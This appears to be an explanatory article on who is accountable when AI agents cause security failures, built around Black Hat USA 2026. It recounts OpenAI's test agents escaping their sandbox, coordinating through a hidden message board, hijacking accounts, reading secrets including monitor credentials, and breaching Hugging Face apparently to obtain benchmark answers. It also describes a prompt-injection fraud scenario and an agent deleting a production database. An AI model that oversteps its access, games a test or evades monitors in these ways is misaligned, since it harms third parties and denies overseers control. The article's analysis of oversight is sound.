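# Black Hat USA 2026 and the question of who is accountable when AI agents cause security failures

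## AI agents, security controls and the meaning of accountability

In August 2026, after the computer security conference Black Hat USA, Tony Anscombe of the security company ESET wrote in WeLiveSecurity's *Black Hat USA 2026* (2026) that AI is quickly outpacing cybersecurity controls. Anscombe thought the clearest lesson of the event was more about who is accountable when something goes wrong than about what AI can do.

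The remark combines two questions. The first is whether organisations are putting AI agents to work faster than they put security controls around them. A security control is any measure that prevents, limits, detects or records harmful actions, such as a limit on which files an account can open or a rule that a manager must approve payments. The second question is who has to answer for a security failure that an agent causes. Good controls don't guarantee clear accountability, and weak controls don't rule it out. A company may guard its agents well but have nobody whose job it is to explain the one failure that gets through, while another may have almost no controls but a named executive who signed for the risk.

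Black Hat began in 1997 and now runs conferences on several continents. The 2026 US event took place from 1 to 6 August at the Mandalay Bay Convention Center in Las Vegas, with four days of training followed by two days of talks. Black Hat (2026) announced more than 100 peer-reviewed talks and more than 120 sponsored sessions, so much of what attendees heard came from companies with something to sell. ESET also sells security products. ReversingLabs (2026) reported a figure of more than 23,000 attendees from the organiser, Informa Tech, up from the 20,000 that Black Hat (2025) counted the year before. AI was the main theme. In a session added late to the programme, OpenAI's engineers explained how the company's own models had broken into Hugging Face, an online repository of AI models.

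### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI model set up to pursue a task by taking actions itself, such as running code, calling software tools or using accounts. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots. On its own, such a model produces text, and a person decides what to do with it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) lists what an agent adds to the model: external tools, outside data sources, memory, a planning routine and permission to act. Six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom wrote the guide jointly.

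Ordinary business software, such as a payroll program, also logs in to other systems and moves data, but it follows steps that a programmer wrote in advance, so anyone who can read the code can work out what it will do. An agent starts from a goal, such as the guide's example, "minimise downtime for this server". Its model generates a step, takes in the result and generates the next one. The same instruction can lead to different actions on different days, partly because the model's output has a random element and its input changes. Some agents also start other agents to handle parts of the job, and the people in charge do not always see them.

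To do any of this, the agent must log in to an account. It presents a secret key or token, as a person types a password, and receives that account's permissions. If the account is an employee's, the agent can open, change and delete everything the employee can. An agent can instead have its own login, called an agent identity, which lets others distinguish its permissions and actions from those of the person it works for. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend this, with only the permissions the task requires. Once logged in, the agent calls tools, which are pieces of software that the model runs by writing a request in a fixed format, for instance to send an email or look up a record.

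An agent that chooses its own steps can cause harm even when no attacker is involved. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a case that ABC News reported on 10 August 2026, in which an AI assistant was supposed to book gym classes. It altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed, and it removed another customer from a waiting list. The user had not approved these steps, and the agent could not reverse the removal.

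### One harmful action, followed through an office

Suppose a wholesaler sets up an agent to read the sales team's shared inbox and keep the customer database up to date. A sales manager gives it a standing instruction to update customers' records when they write in with changes. The IT department connects the agent through the manager's account, because that takes ten minutes and setting up a separate account takes a week. The manager's account can edit every field of every record, but nobody mentions this to the manager.

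One night a thief sends an email that appears to come from a regular customer and gives a new phone number and a new bank account for refunds. The agent logs in, reads the message, finds the customer's record and generates separate requests to change the phone number and the bank account. A connector, a small program that the wholesaler bought from an outside supplier, passes both requests to the database. According to the supplier's manual, the connector handles only contact details, but a bug lets payment details through as well. The database software confirms that the sales manager's login is allowed to edit the bank account field and makes the change. Nine days later the wholesaler pays a £6,000 refund to the thief.

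The thief used a polite email to exploit the agent's access to a database that the thief couldn't access directly. Security engineers call this pattern a "confused deputy", in which someone with few permissions gets a trusted program with many permissions to act for them. The email could also have contained a prompt injection, text that an attacker plants in material the model will read so that the model treats it as an instruction. The law firm Mallesons describes a similar case, in which a malicious email tricks an agent into sending company information to an outsider.

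When the real customer complains, the wholesaler checks its logs, which show that the sales manager changed the bank details at 2:14 a.m. The guide from the Australian Signals Directorate describes a similar scenario, in which a procurement agent's actions leave records that look legitimate and so delay discovery. In both scenarios the company has logs but lacks an audit trail, meaning records sufficient to show who or what took an action, on whose authority and when.

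The controls that would have helped are ordinary. The agent could not have changed the bank account if it had had its own login and permission to edit only phone numbers and addresses. A rule requiring someone to call the customer before any payment details change would have caught the fraud the next morning. The question is whether companies adopt such controls when they deploy an agent, later, or only after money is lost.

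### Who could answer for it

The thief is the obvious culprit but also the person the wholesaler is least likely to find, so attention turns to the businesses and people who made the theft possible.

The wholesaler is the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent to work and gives it access to systems. It chose the account and the permissions, and chose to let payment details change without a phone call. Its sales manager wrote a loose instruction but had no say in how IT connected the agent. The supplier sold a connector that did more than its manual stated.

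The model developer, the company that trains the AI model, is further back in the chain. It knows better than its customers how easily a model mistakes the contents of an email for an instruction. It can also build in safeguards, which are security controls in or around the model that stop it from doing harm. A cloud host may run the model on its own computers and sell access to it. The host probably knows nothing about refunds, but it may have records of what the model received and produced, and it can cut off a customer.

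One company can hold several of these roles. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both model developer and deployer, so it cannot use the common excuse that another firm should have dealt with the problem. In the wholesaler's case, nearly everyone can use that excuse. The developer can blame the permissions, the wholesaler can blame the connector, and the supplier can blame the wholesaler for not checking what it had installed.

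### Responsibility, accountability and liability

People use these words almost interchangeably in ordinary speech, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) describes moral responsibility as intertwined with the other two. Distinguishing the three makes the wholesaler's case much easier to follow.

Responsibility for a harm means having the task of preventing or dealing with it, or having contributed to it by a choice. Many people can be partly responsible for the same harm. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most accounts of moral responsibility share three conditions: the person had some causal influence on the outcome, could have known what might follow, and was free to act differently. The IT department meets all three. The sales manager's instruction helped cause the loss, but the manager did not know whose account the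 agent was using, which is a fair excuse for most of the loss.

Accountability is narrower. It means being the identifiable person or body that must explain what happened and bear the consequences. If the wholesaler's head of operations approved the agent, they must answer to the customer and the board, even if they had never heard of the connector. If somebody in IT added the agent without approval because they thought it would save time, there may be nobody in that position. This is an accountability gap, in which an agent can cause harm but no identifiable person or body has to answer for it. CISA (2026), the US government's civilian cybersecurity agency, named accountability gaps among the new risks when it announced the joint guide. The guide gives the example of several agents that each handle a small part of approving a payment, with logs so scattered that investigators struggle to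 tell which component or design choice caused an error.

Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation or suffer a penalty. The wholesaler may well have to pay the refund again, this time to the right customer. It might then try to recover the £6,000 from the supplier, and the outcome could depend on a clause in the purchase contract that nobody read. The sales manager will probably pay nothing. So the thief deserves most of the blame, the head of operations has to explain what happened, and the wholesaler bears the loss, though an insurer or the supplier might cover part of it.

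An AI agent can generate an account of what it did, though that account may be wrong, and it has no money or job to lose.

### The "responsibility gap"

Concern that nobody may be responsible for the harm a machine causes predates today's AI agents. In *The responsibility gap* (2004), Andreas Matthias started from the principle that people are responsible only for what they can control. A manufacturer normally controls how a machine behaves, and passes that control to the operator through a manual that explains what the machine will do. This no longer works if the machine keeps learning after it is sold. Matthias imagined a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making them miss an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and no operator ordered it. Matthias argued that holding either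 responsible would be unjust, so society must either give up such machines, which was unrealistic, or find new ways to deal with the gap in responsibility.

The standard reply is that the people who design and deploy a machine remain answerable for those decisions, whatever the machine does next. Johnson (2014), in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, argues that whether a responsibility gap opens depends on human choices, not on how complex the technology is. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, which says a manufacturer might still be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning. The reply seems a good standard for the office agent, because somebody chose to give it an account with permission to change that bank account, even though nobody chose the change itself.

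The reply does not name a responsible person. Philosophers call the difficulty of finding one the problem of "many hands", and it long predates machine learning. In the 1980s a computer-controlled radiation machine, the Therac-25, massively overdosed six patients and contributed to the deaths of three. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, the causes included software errors, inadequate testing and poor follow-up of accident reports, and the investigators found it hard to blame a single person. Many of the people involved could have acted differently. That is a reason to decide who is accountable before an accident, because afterwards everyone can blame someone else.

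### What the evidence can show

Anscombe's claim about pace needs numbers. Surveys can show how many organisations use agents and how many of those have given them separate logins or limited their permissions. But respondents are describing their own employers, and a single survey cannot show that one thing is outrunning another, which takes data from at least two dates. Experiments can test whether a control stops a specific kind of failure, though the conditions may be easier or harder than in a real office. A documented incident proves that a failure can happen, and a good account of it also shows who knew what and who decided to carry on. It cannot show how often such failures happen, and the company at fault often wrote the account. Conference speakers can report what practitioners see before it appears in any survey, though what their employers sell may influence what they say.

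Statutes and court rulings carry more weight on accountability because they determine whom a court can order to pay. A government lawsuit, such as California's November 2026 suit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, shows how that government interprets the law, but its allegations remain unproven unless a court upholds them. Contracts and insurance policies show who agreed in advance to bear a loss and who deliberately avoided doing so. Official guidance sets out what agencies think companies should do, but companies can ignore it unless a law or contract requires them to follow it.

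## What speakers and observers said at the conference

Tony Anscombe discusses accountability only at the end of the article in WeLiveSecurity, ESET's news site. He argues that humans must take full responsibility for AI because it is within their control. AI agents log in, use tools and receive permissions much as employees do, he says, but without the oversight, policy and governance that would make them accountable. People then talk about what "AI did", although humans set its tasks and guardrails. If a system is not under control, Anscombe argues, humans should switch it off and re-task it with the right controls in place.

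A new bookkeeper has a manager, a contract and a limit on the payments they can approve, and knows that the company can dismiss them. The wholesaler's agent in the earlier example received the sales manager's permissions but none of these safeguards. The agent has nothing to lose, but governance can make clear which person is accountable for it.

Anscombe doesn't say which person that is, even though several people, often at different firms, usually share the work of setting tasks and guardrails. People can easily agree that "we" must take responsibility, partly because agreeing doesn't commit anyone in particular.

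*Black Hat 2026*, theCUBE Research's analysis written after the conference, makes the security team responsible for setting and enforcing limits, and the part of the business that uses the agent accountable for the outcome. According to the analysis, a person can own a process without approving each action in it, as long as the riskier ones, such as payments, trigger a check. This addresses a common worry that accountability would mean approving every step and so defeat the purpose of having an agent.

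### Whether David Weston made the point

Anscombe had been making the point about accountability in talks for some months, and wrote that several presenters at Black Hat made it too. Anscombe named only one of them, David Weston, Microsoft's corporate vice president for agentic security. The article gives Weston's words "in summary" and not as a quotation.

Weston gave a keynote on 5 August titled "The End of Rare: Defending When Offense Is Cheap". According to *MSFT Agentic Security Lead Says AI Is Making Critical Vulnerabilities Less Rare* (2026), by the security research firm IANS, Weston argued that defenders have always relied on the most serious software flaws being rare, and that AI is making such flaws easier to find. Weston put the volume of vulnerabilities at nine times its level in March. Other reports describe a talk on a different subject.

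Weston proposed writing safer code in the first place. According to CIO Dive, Weston said about 70% of vulnerabilities involve errors in how a program handles memory, and safer programming languages could eliminate them. In an interview for SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft looks beyond faster patching to safer software in the AI era* (2026), Weston also recommended formal verification, or proving mathematically that a critical piece of code does what it should. Forrester, a research and advisory firm, summarised the keynote in similar terms. None of the accounts from IANS, SiliconANGLE and Forrester includes a remark about making agents accountable, and neither does the description Microsoft (2026) published in advance.

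Weston may still have said it. Anscombe doesn't claim that the remark came from the keynote, and it closely matches what Weston's employer publishes. In July, Microsoft's *Least privilege for AI agents* (2026) warned that agents carry out chains of actions without a human approving each one. Elsewhere Microsoft recommends that every agent have a human sponsor who reviews its permissions and checks that the company still needs it. The view is certainly Microsoft's and very probably Weston's, but Anscombe's summary is the only evidence that Weston expressed it at Black Hat.

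The argument doesn't depend on Weston having made it. Who said it matters more for Anscombe's claim that this was the lesson of the event, because a keynote speaker's remark would have reached far more people than an aside in a smaller room.

### The dispute over regulation

Senior US officials opened the conference on 4 August. Sean Cairncross, the White House National Cyber Director, argued against regulating AI. He said a "regulatory regime" would strangle innovation and be obsolete 48 hours after it had gone through the process, according to CyberScoop's *National cyber director lays out White House plans to secure AI*. He wanted a "flexible, adaptable structure" instead, through which government and industry share information and respond quickly when something goes wrong.

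In CIO Dive's milder account, Cairncross objected to an "overly prescriptive" regime. The direct quotations don't include that qualifier. If Cairncross did mean the milder version, the two positions, Cairncross's and Anscombe's, differ only slightly.

The administration already had a structure of this kind. An executive order in June told national security agencies to develop classified tests for models capable of sophisticated cyberattacks, and developers can volunteer their models for testing for up to 30 days before a wider release. CSIS, a Washington think tank, reported in *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* that a leaked earlier draft had allowed 90 days. CSIS thought the cut was probably a compromise between officials worried about security and officials who feared that regulation would make the United States lose its lead over China.

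Joseph Alm, an assistant secretary at the Department of Homeland Security, defended the same approach on 6 August. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Alm thought more frequent conversations between officials and AI executives would prevent more crises than regulation would. He also said the government would not sit by while a company built a "Terminator factory". When asked how the government would prevent that, he said there were plenty of tools but declined to name any. Withholding that information may be sensible if the aim is to keep companies cautious, but it is much less useful for accountability, because a company can't know in advance what it will have to answer for and the public can't tell whether the government did its part.

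Anscombe replied in one sentence that without some form of regulation, the boundaries on the use of AI remain blurred. Anscombe was responding to Nick Andersen, the acting director of CISA, who had called for "ruthless prioritization", and agreed with that phrase before adding the point about regulation. But Andersen was talking about what to protect first, given that nobody can secure everything at once, according to the fuller quotation in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) coverage of the session. Andersen's priorities were public health and safety, national security and the economy. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Andersen used almost the same words that week about CISA's own workload, after the agency lost many of its staff in 2025. Anscombe was therefore in effect answering Cairncross, though Andersen did back Cairncross's plans for carrying out the executive order.

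There is a good case for Cairncross's position. A regulation requiring a particular test or technical defence could easily be out of date before it took effect, especially if the number of known flaws can rise ninefold in five months. Companies would then spend money on compliance that they could have spent on security. Alm argued similarly that even the smartest people in the field don't know where AI is heading, so officials shouldn't try to define it.

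Many rules don't describe the technology. A rule could require a company to name the person accountable for each agent, keep records of what the agent did, or report an intrusion within a fixed number of days. These rules wouldn't need rewriting when a new model came out, and the 48-hour argument barely applies to them.

Information sharing also depends on who chooses to take part and what the government chooses to examine. Nextgov's *Top cyber official wants US open-source AI adopted worldwide* (2026) reported that, on the day Cairncross spoke, the White House told developers its testing programme would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. In the same session, Cairncross said the administration wanted the world to adopt American open-source AI.

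Anscombe doesn't say what regulation should contain, so the reply is rather thin. Chris Inglis, a former National Cyber Director, came closer to a proposal in a talk that SC Media covered. He wanted government and industry to define standards for developing and using AI, reward responsible development and establish "reasonable liability". This side has the better argument on accountability, because the government can learn what happened from shared information without settling who has to pay for it.

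Asked about the shortage of people in cybersecurity, Katherine Sutton, the Pentagon's assistant secretary for cyber policy, said that you wouldn't want a pediatrician performing heart surgery. Anscombe, who otherwise thought the keynotes felt like a party-political speech for the midterm elections, called the analogy fabulous. Security teams have people but often lack the right specialists. This shortage affects accountability as well as defence, because an executive who has to explain what an agent did needs someone who can read its logs. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, warned that companies replacing interns and entry-level staff with AI lose the people who would have become those specialists.

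### Separate identities, "agency" and treating agents as people

Fotis Chantzis, who leads agent security at OpenAI, made the most concrete proposal. According to IANS's *Black Hat* (2026), he said each agent should have its own identity, permissions that fit its immediate task, and an audit trail of the tools and systems it used. Chantzis said that a company can't really authorise what it can't identify. A separate monitoring layer could assess an agent's requests for more access, so that a person would not have to approve every step.

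With these in place, the wholesaler could have identified the agent from its log. They would not stop an agent from doing harm within its permissions, such as when an agent whose job includes updating bank details replaces them with a thief's.

Ben Hanson of Zenity, a company that sells security for AI agents, built a talk around that weakness. According to SC Media, Hanson compared privilege to a volume knob that an administrator turns up or down. Hanson compared agency, meaning an agent's capacity to choose and carry out actions, to a mixing desk with eight sliders. "Authority", what the agent is allowed to do, is only one slider. Others include "intent", what it is trying to do, and "context", the information that shapes its decisions.

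Hanson gave the example of a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in nine seconds. The controls confirmed that the agent had permission to delete, but nothing checked whether anyone's request involved deleting the database. Hanson recommends responding to such a failure by asking what in the system's structure allowed it, rather than which control failed.

That is good advice for an engineer, but it carries a risk for accountability. Nobody can call a "structure" before a board or take it to court, and an investigation that stops at the design will leave out whoever designed the structure and whoever approved it. Hanson also admitted that "we don't know how to govern agency", although Hanson's company sells products for that purpose.

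Dwayne McDaniel of GitGuardian, another security company, objected to comparing agents with employees. McDaniel was speaking at BSides Las Vegas, a separate conference held the same week. McDaniel argued that people name agents, think of them as alive and then govern them like staff, giving them long-lasting keys just as they give people passwords. "Nothing that's not human should have a password," McDaniel said. Engineers stopped treating servers like pets once cloud computing made them disposable, and McDaniel wanted them to treat agents as disposable too.

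The practical disagreement with Chantzis is smaller than it sounds, because McDaniel also wanted systems to establish which agent is asking for access, whether it should be there and what it is trying to do. But the warning about language is a good one, since a company that talks about its agent as a colleague will find it easier to blame the agent. Even Anscombe, who insists that humans are behind everything AI does, wrote in a companion article for WeLiveSecurity that OpenAI's agents had overloaded a system "in their excitement".

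Others doubted the underlying problem was new. Jonathon Ellison of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre said many organisations face a more immediate danger from known weaknesses that have built up over years of underinvestment, according to Nextgov's *AI advances are pushing governments to treat cyberattacks as routine* (2026). Cairncross similarly argued that AI models expose old problems and don't necessarily create new ones.

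*How AI anxieties dominated the summer's big cybersecurity conference* (Geller, 2026) is a conversation among three reporters. One of them, Alissa Irei, repeated a story from a member of the team that ran the conference's network. A Fortune 500 company had set up a server with no access control to connect its AI tools to its other systems. The network team said they could have erased all of the company's security tools. Geller called this a traditional security failure and not an AI failure, but said it did more damage than usual because companies now want to connect AI to everything.

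The story is second-hand and the company is anonymous, but it suggests that some companies lacked security controls long before they adopted AI agents, and that the agents have made their absence more damaging. If so, the claim that AI is outpacing security controls needs correcting, and the case for holding people responsible is stronger, because managers had years of warning about these weaknesses.

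### What the speakers were selling

On 3 August, two days before the main talks began, ESET announced new AI security products at the conference. The press release, published by IT Business Net as *ESET Showcases Cutting-Edge AI Security at Black Hat 2026* (2026), describes a feature called AI Behavioral Monitoring that blocks agents when they act outside the expected scope of their task. Anscombe's companion article ends by calling for nearly the same thing, saying that companies must monitor their agents and need an automated way to stop one that misbehaves. ESET planned to include the feature for customers at no additional cost, but one of its managers called the new features an opportunity for sales partners to "grow recurring security services".

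Anscombe may well believe all this, and it may well be right. Many of the other speakers and observers had similar interests. Microsoft sells Agent 365, which Axios' *Microsoft debuts Agent 365 to manage the AI agent flood* (2025) described as a way for IT teams to manage agents alongside users and devices. TheCUBE, a sister business of theCUBE Research, was a paid media partner of the conference. Forrester advises companies on these questions and had two analysts on the programme. SiliconANGLE's *Finding big money for AI and a smaller world for security* (2026) complained of million-dollar booths for "overfunded agentic security startups".

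So many people recommend separate identities and better logs that this has become the industry's standard advice, but their agreement isn't evidence that the advice works or that many companies follow it. The agreement also counts for less because several of them sell the same kind of tool. Hanson's admission and Anscombe's call to switch agents off deserve more weight because they help nobody's sales. The call for regulation is harder to judge, since rules that required monitoring would bring ESET new customers.

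The programme also gives some reason to doubt that accountability was the main lesson of the event. Before the conference, *AI Agents Take Center Stage at Black Hat USA 2026* (Rousseau, 2026) counted 35 of 121 briefings as directly relevant to AI security, though Rousseau works for Straiker, a company that sells AI security. But Forrester called the conference "a code event through and through", at which "human risk barely registered". Forrester's idea of human risk includes the people who will supervise agents and approve their actions, among others. Its analysts also found it unclear who is responsible for dealing with agents that drift from their instructions, because speakers used terms such as "AI security" and "AI governance" for overlapping things.

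Accountability was Anscombe's conclusion from the week, and a few speakers shared it, but most of the conference was about other things. Forrester's complaint arguably supports Anscombe's view, since an industry that spends a week on code and hardly mentions supervisors has probably not settled who answers for an agent.

### Switching an agent off

Anscombe calls switching off a system that is not under control a "simple solution." The principle is hard to fault, though it is less simple in practice. It is also a useful test, because if nobody at a company knows who can stop an agent, it is doubtful that anyone there is accountable for it.

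A security failure can go unnoticed until the damage is done. In the OpenAI case, according to Forrester, none of the agents' activity triggered an alert. The wholesaler noticed only after it had paid the thief. Hanson's database was gone in nine seconds, too fast for anyone to step in.

The person who notices an AI agent misbehaving also needs the authority to act. TheCUBE Research describes "orphaned" agents, which keep their access after the employee responsible for them has changed jobs or left. An analyst who sees one behaving oddly at night may have nobody to ask, and may reasonably fear shutting down something important. If the agent uses an open-weight model, the model's developer can't step in either, because the copy runs on somebody else's computers.

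By then other work may depend on the agent. Michael Duffy, the US government's acting chief information security officer, said at the conference that "things cannot go down for an extended period of time". He was talking about government systems under attack, but an agent that handles payroll or insurance claims would present the same problem. The company's login setup also matters. The wholesaler's agent used the sales manager's account, so IT could not have blocked the account without locking out the manager.

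Re-tasking is even harder because someone must work out what went wrong before choosing the correct controls. According to Anscombe's companion article, OpenAI halted the activity in June, fixed the flaws it had found and resumed in July with new guardrails. The intrusion into Hugging Face happened after the restart.

The automated stop that Anscombe proposes in that article is a better answer to the nine-second problem. It moves the human decision earlier, because someone has to define in advance what counts as unacceptable behavior by an agent. That person should be accountable both for harmful actions the system misses and for legitimate work it halts by mistake, such as payroll. A company can impose such a stop only on its own agents, and Anscombe accepts that criminals won't limit theirs.

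Switching off an AI agent cannot undo an irreversible action it has already taken. The advice in IANS's coverage is to automate high-volume tasks that people can reverse, and to require human approval for actions that could disrupt operations or cause permanent damage.

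## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The trouble began in May and the breach came in July, so OpenAI had weeks in which somebody could have switched its agents off. People at OpenAI had several chances to stop during that time, and each time they either chose to carry on or lacked information that a colleague already had. Anscombe wrote in the companion article for WeLiveSecurity that OpenAI's talk at Black Hat dispelled the idea that an AI attack happens too fast for anyone to step in.

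The models left their sandbox, a computing environment meant to isolate them from other systems, and entered Hugging Face's systems.

### Testing without the usual safeguards

Before OpenAI releases its models, it tests how well they can hack to learn which safeguards they need. One of its tests, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack. OpenAI ran it without the filters that block dangerous requests in its products, because a model that refuses to hack will score badly however skilled it is. OpenAI (2026) wrote in its first public statement, on 21 July, that it had left these filters off intentionally.

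Two models took part in the intrusion. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can now use. The other, an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, did most of the damage.

Testing this way is easy to defend, because someone has to find out what a model can do before the public can use it. But with the safeguards off, safety depended entirely on the sandbox and on someone monitoring activity inside it.

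Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees emailed top executives to say that the company wasn't monitoring its newest models properly during tests. According to The New York Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), the executives answered that the tests had to move as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. The employees said the company added no security protocols, in a passage that Marcus (2026) reproduces in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*. Marcus, a longstanding critic of the AI industry, thought the management should be replaced.

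The executives who received those emails were the first people who could have acted. According to a Chinese summary of the newspaper's story, *消息称 AI 失控前 OpenAI 已接到员工警告，但高层选择无视* (杨, 2026), staff said many day-to-day security decisions fell to Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Dane Stuckey, its chief information security officer. That makes them the obvious people to ask, though it doesn't show that either read the emails. A spokesman replied that OpenAI takes every security report seriously and has internal channels for raising concerns, and accepted that it needed to improve faster.

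Reuters' *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years* (2026) traced internal complaints about security to before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. General complaints don't predict a particular breach, because a company that grows this fast will always have some employees who think it is careless. But the two emails were specifically about monitoring during tests, and that monitoring later failed.

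### Signs in May and June

On 8 May OpenAI accidentally gave an agent a training task it could not complete, because the task needed files from the internet and the agent had no internet access. Other agents received similarly broken tasks. By 26 May some agents were leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet, though OpenAI had allowed neither. Around the same time, an internal team noticed an agent leaving messages and several instances of agents reaching the internet, according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August. The report does not identify the team or explain what it did with the information.

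That team could have raised the alarm, and its managers could have made sure someone in security heard it. OpenAI later admitted that it lacked clear rules for escalating such concerns, so the team may well have thought it had found a research curiosity.

Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reported that OpenAI's agents hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and probed the site for vulnerabilities nearly two months before the main attack. OpenAI says it has no evidence connecting its agents' use of these accounts in late May to the July breach, and that the agents used them during unrelated research. It is unclear whether anyone at OpenAI knew about this at the time, but anyone who did should have told Hugging Face.

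The next warning came on 27 June, when a security tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research network. This warning reached the right responders, who traced the activity to agents in an ExploitGym run and found that the agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop.

This was the clearest missed chance in the incident, because the on-call staff had an alert, knew its cause, and could have recommended a stop. OpenAI has not published their reasons for not doing so. They may have taken the alert as a sign that the test was working as planned, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to behave like hackers.

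Two accounts published soon after the conference also need correcting in light of the 27 June alert. Forrester wrote that none of the agents' activity had triggered an alert, but OpenAI's later report contradicts this. Anscombe's article does not separate the agents' activity in late June from the outage that finally stopped it, so it omits the week in which OpenAI knew something was wrong and let the run continue.

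### The outage and the restart

Late on 4 July, the agents overloaded a software service they shared, and it went down. After an alert on 5 July, OpenAI opened a security incident. This time the responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of the service. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and, over two days, closed the weaknesses they had found. OpenAI reported the flaw to the service's supplier on 6 July and restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, though Anscombe dates the restart to 8 July. Either way, agents were back on the internet just after midnight UTC on 8 July.

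The leaders of the July response did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published alongside the technical report. That post mentions only the team that had seen the signs in May, but on-call staff had also found the message board on 27 June, eight days before the incident opened. Part of the failure to pass on information therefore occurred within incident response, not only between that team and security.

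The leaders knew the service was damaged, so they repaired it, but they didn't know that agents had been communicating with one another and reaching the internet for weeks. Had they known, they might have asked whether the models had learned this behavior. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which draws on the video of the Black Hat talk, dates the start of training for the highly persistent model to 11 June, when the message board was already in use.

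Anscombe says notes left by earlier agents survived the clean-up and helped the later ones. OpenAI says the rebuild wiped the message board, and agents trained while the old board existed created a new one. If OpenAI is right, even a perfect clean-up of the service would not have fixed the main problem, which was by then in the model.

Whoever approved the restart had the most power at this point. OpenAI has not said who that was, and in August it promised to clarify who can approve a restart, which suggests that this may have been unclear even inside the company. The leaders of the response could have asked for a review of the agents' activity before the tests resumed, and the people who had seen the signs in May and June could have told them why it was needed.

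### From the intrusion to the admission

The agents began using other people's Hugging Face accounts on 10 July and reached the company's production systems, which run its live service, between 11 and 13 July, without anyone at OpenAI noticing. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 700 agents took part in the attack. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that investigators recovered about 17,600 agent actions spanning roughly four and a half days.

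Hugging Face noticed the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the intrusion, that it did not know which model powered them, and that it had reported the matter to law enforcement. Its investigators first tried to analyse the attack with leading commercial models. Those models' safeguards blocked the requests because they contained real attack commands, whereas OpenAI had turned off the safeguards on the models that carried out the attack. The investigators then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they could run on their own computers.

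On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Two days later, at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, a security tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity on the company's network. Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37, about five and a half hours after the alert. In the meantime the agents had read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. These included credentials for the security tool's own sensors, according to *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026). The agents had also gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. The responders had the power to stop the runs sooner, but they may have needed some of that time to find out which runs were to blame. OpenAI is now building a tool to halt tests by type.

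On 20 July the investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face replied that it had already revoked two of them because of its own breach, and that it had found the name of an OpenAI server while investigating. OpenAI learned from this reply that it had been the attacker, and said so publicly the next day.

OpenAI deserves some credit for that speed, since another company might have spent a month consulting lawyers. But its statement of 21 July was unclear about who had detected what. Right after describing how the models had broken into Hugging Face's servers, OpenAI wrote that its security team "discovered this anomalous activity internally", but the team had discovered the activity on OpenAI's own network. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*,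 noted that the August report showed OpenAI had been unaware of the breach at Hugging Face for a week.

OpenAI blocked ExploitGym on 20 July. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down all work involving the research model and closely related models, but on 29 July they found another version still running.

The 27 June alert came on a Saturday, the outage began on the Fourth of July, the breach of Hugging Face took up most of a weekend, and 19 July was a Sunday. OpenAI doesn't list weekend staffing among the causes, and it may have made no difference. But a company that runs agents on weekends also needs people on duty then who can decide to stop them.

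### What the agents reached

According to OpenAI, the agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained full control of at least one. They obtained credentials for several internal systems, including the company's messaging platform, and downloaded four private collections of source code. They also altered one private collection and proposed a code change that never went live.

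Hugging Face's disclosure was more cautious. It confirmed unauthorised access to "a limited set of internal datasets" and several credentials, and said it was still checking whether customer data was involved. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Hugging Face later said in a technical report that the only customer assets the agents reached were solutions to ExploitGym and a related test, stored in five datasets. It found no tampering with the public models and datasets it hosts, and verified that the software it distributes was clean. This mattered most to everyone else, because many organisations download models from the site and a tampered one could have spread widely.

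The two companies' accounts conflict on one point. In July OpenAI said its models had obtained test solutions directly from Hugging Face's production database. Crosley writes in *OpenAI's Agent Broke Into Hugging Face to Cheat a Benchmark* that network restrictions kept the agents out of that database. OpenAI's August report describes access to datasets and database credentials but does not repeat the July claim.

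The agents also broke into an application that a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, had left open to anyone on the internet. OpenAI said in its July updates that its models had used four accounts on four outside services during the incident. Several parties therefore contributed to the harm in a small way, including users who had exposed their credentials and companies whose software had flaws. But none of them ran the agents, and their carelessness doesn't make OpenAI any less accountable.

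OpenAI said the incident did not affect its own customers' data.

### What OpenAI found wrong with its own controls

Many AI models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they act. OpenAI already had automated monitors that checked this text for signs of trouble. It used them on many of its training runs and on most of its employees' use of coding agents, but not on the tests that led to the breach. OpenAI says that if the monitoring system in use by August had been running, it would have sent the security team an urgent alert more than a day before the models breached Hugging Face.

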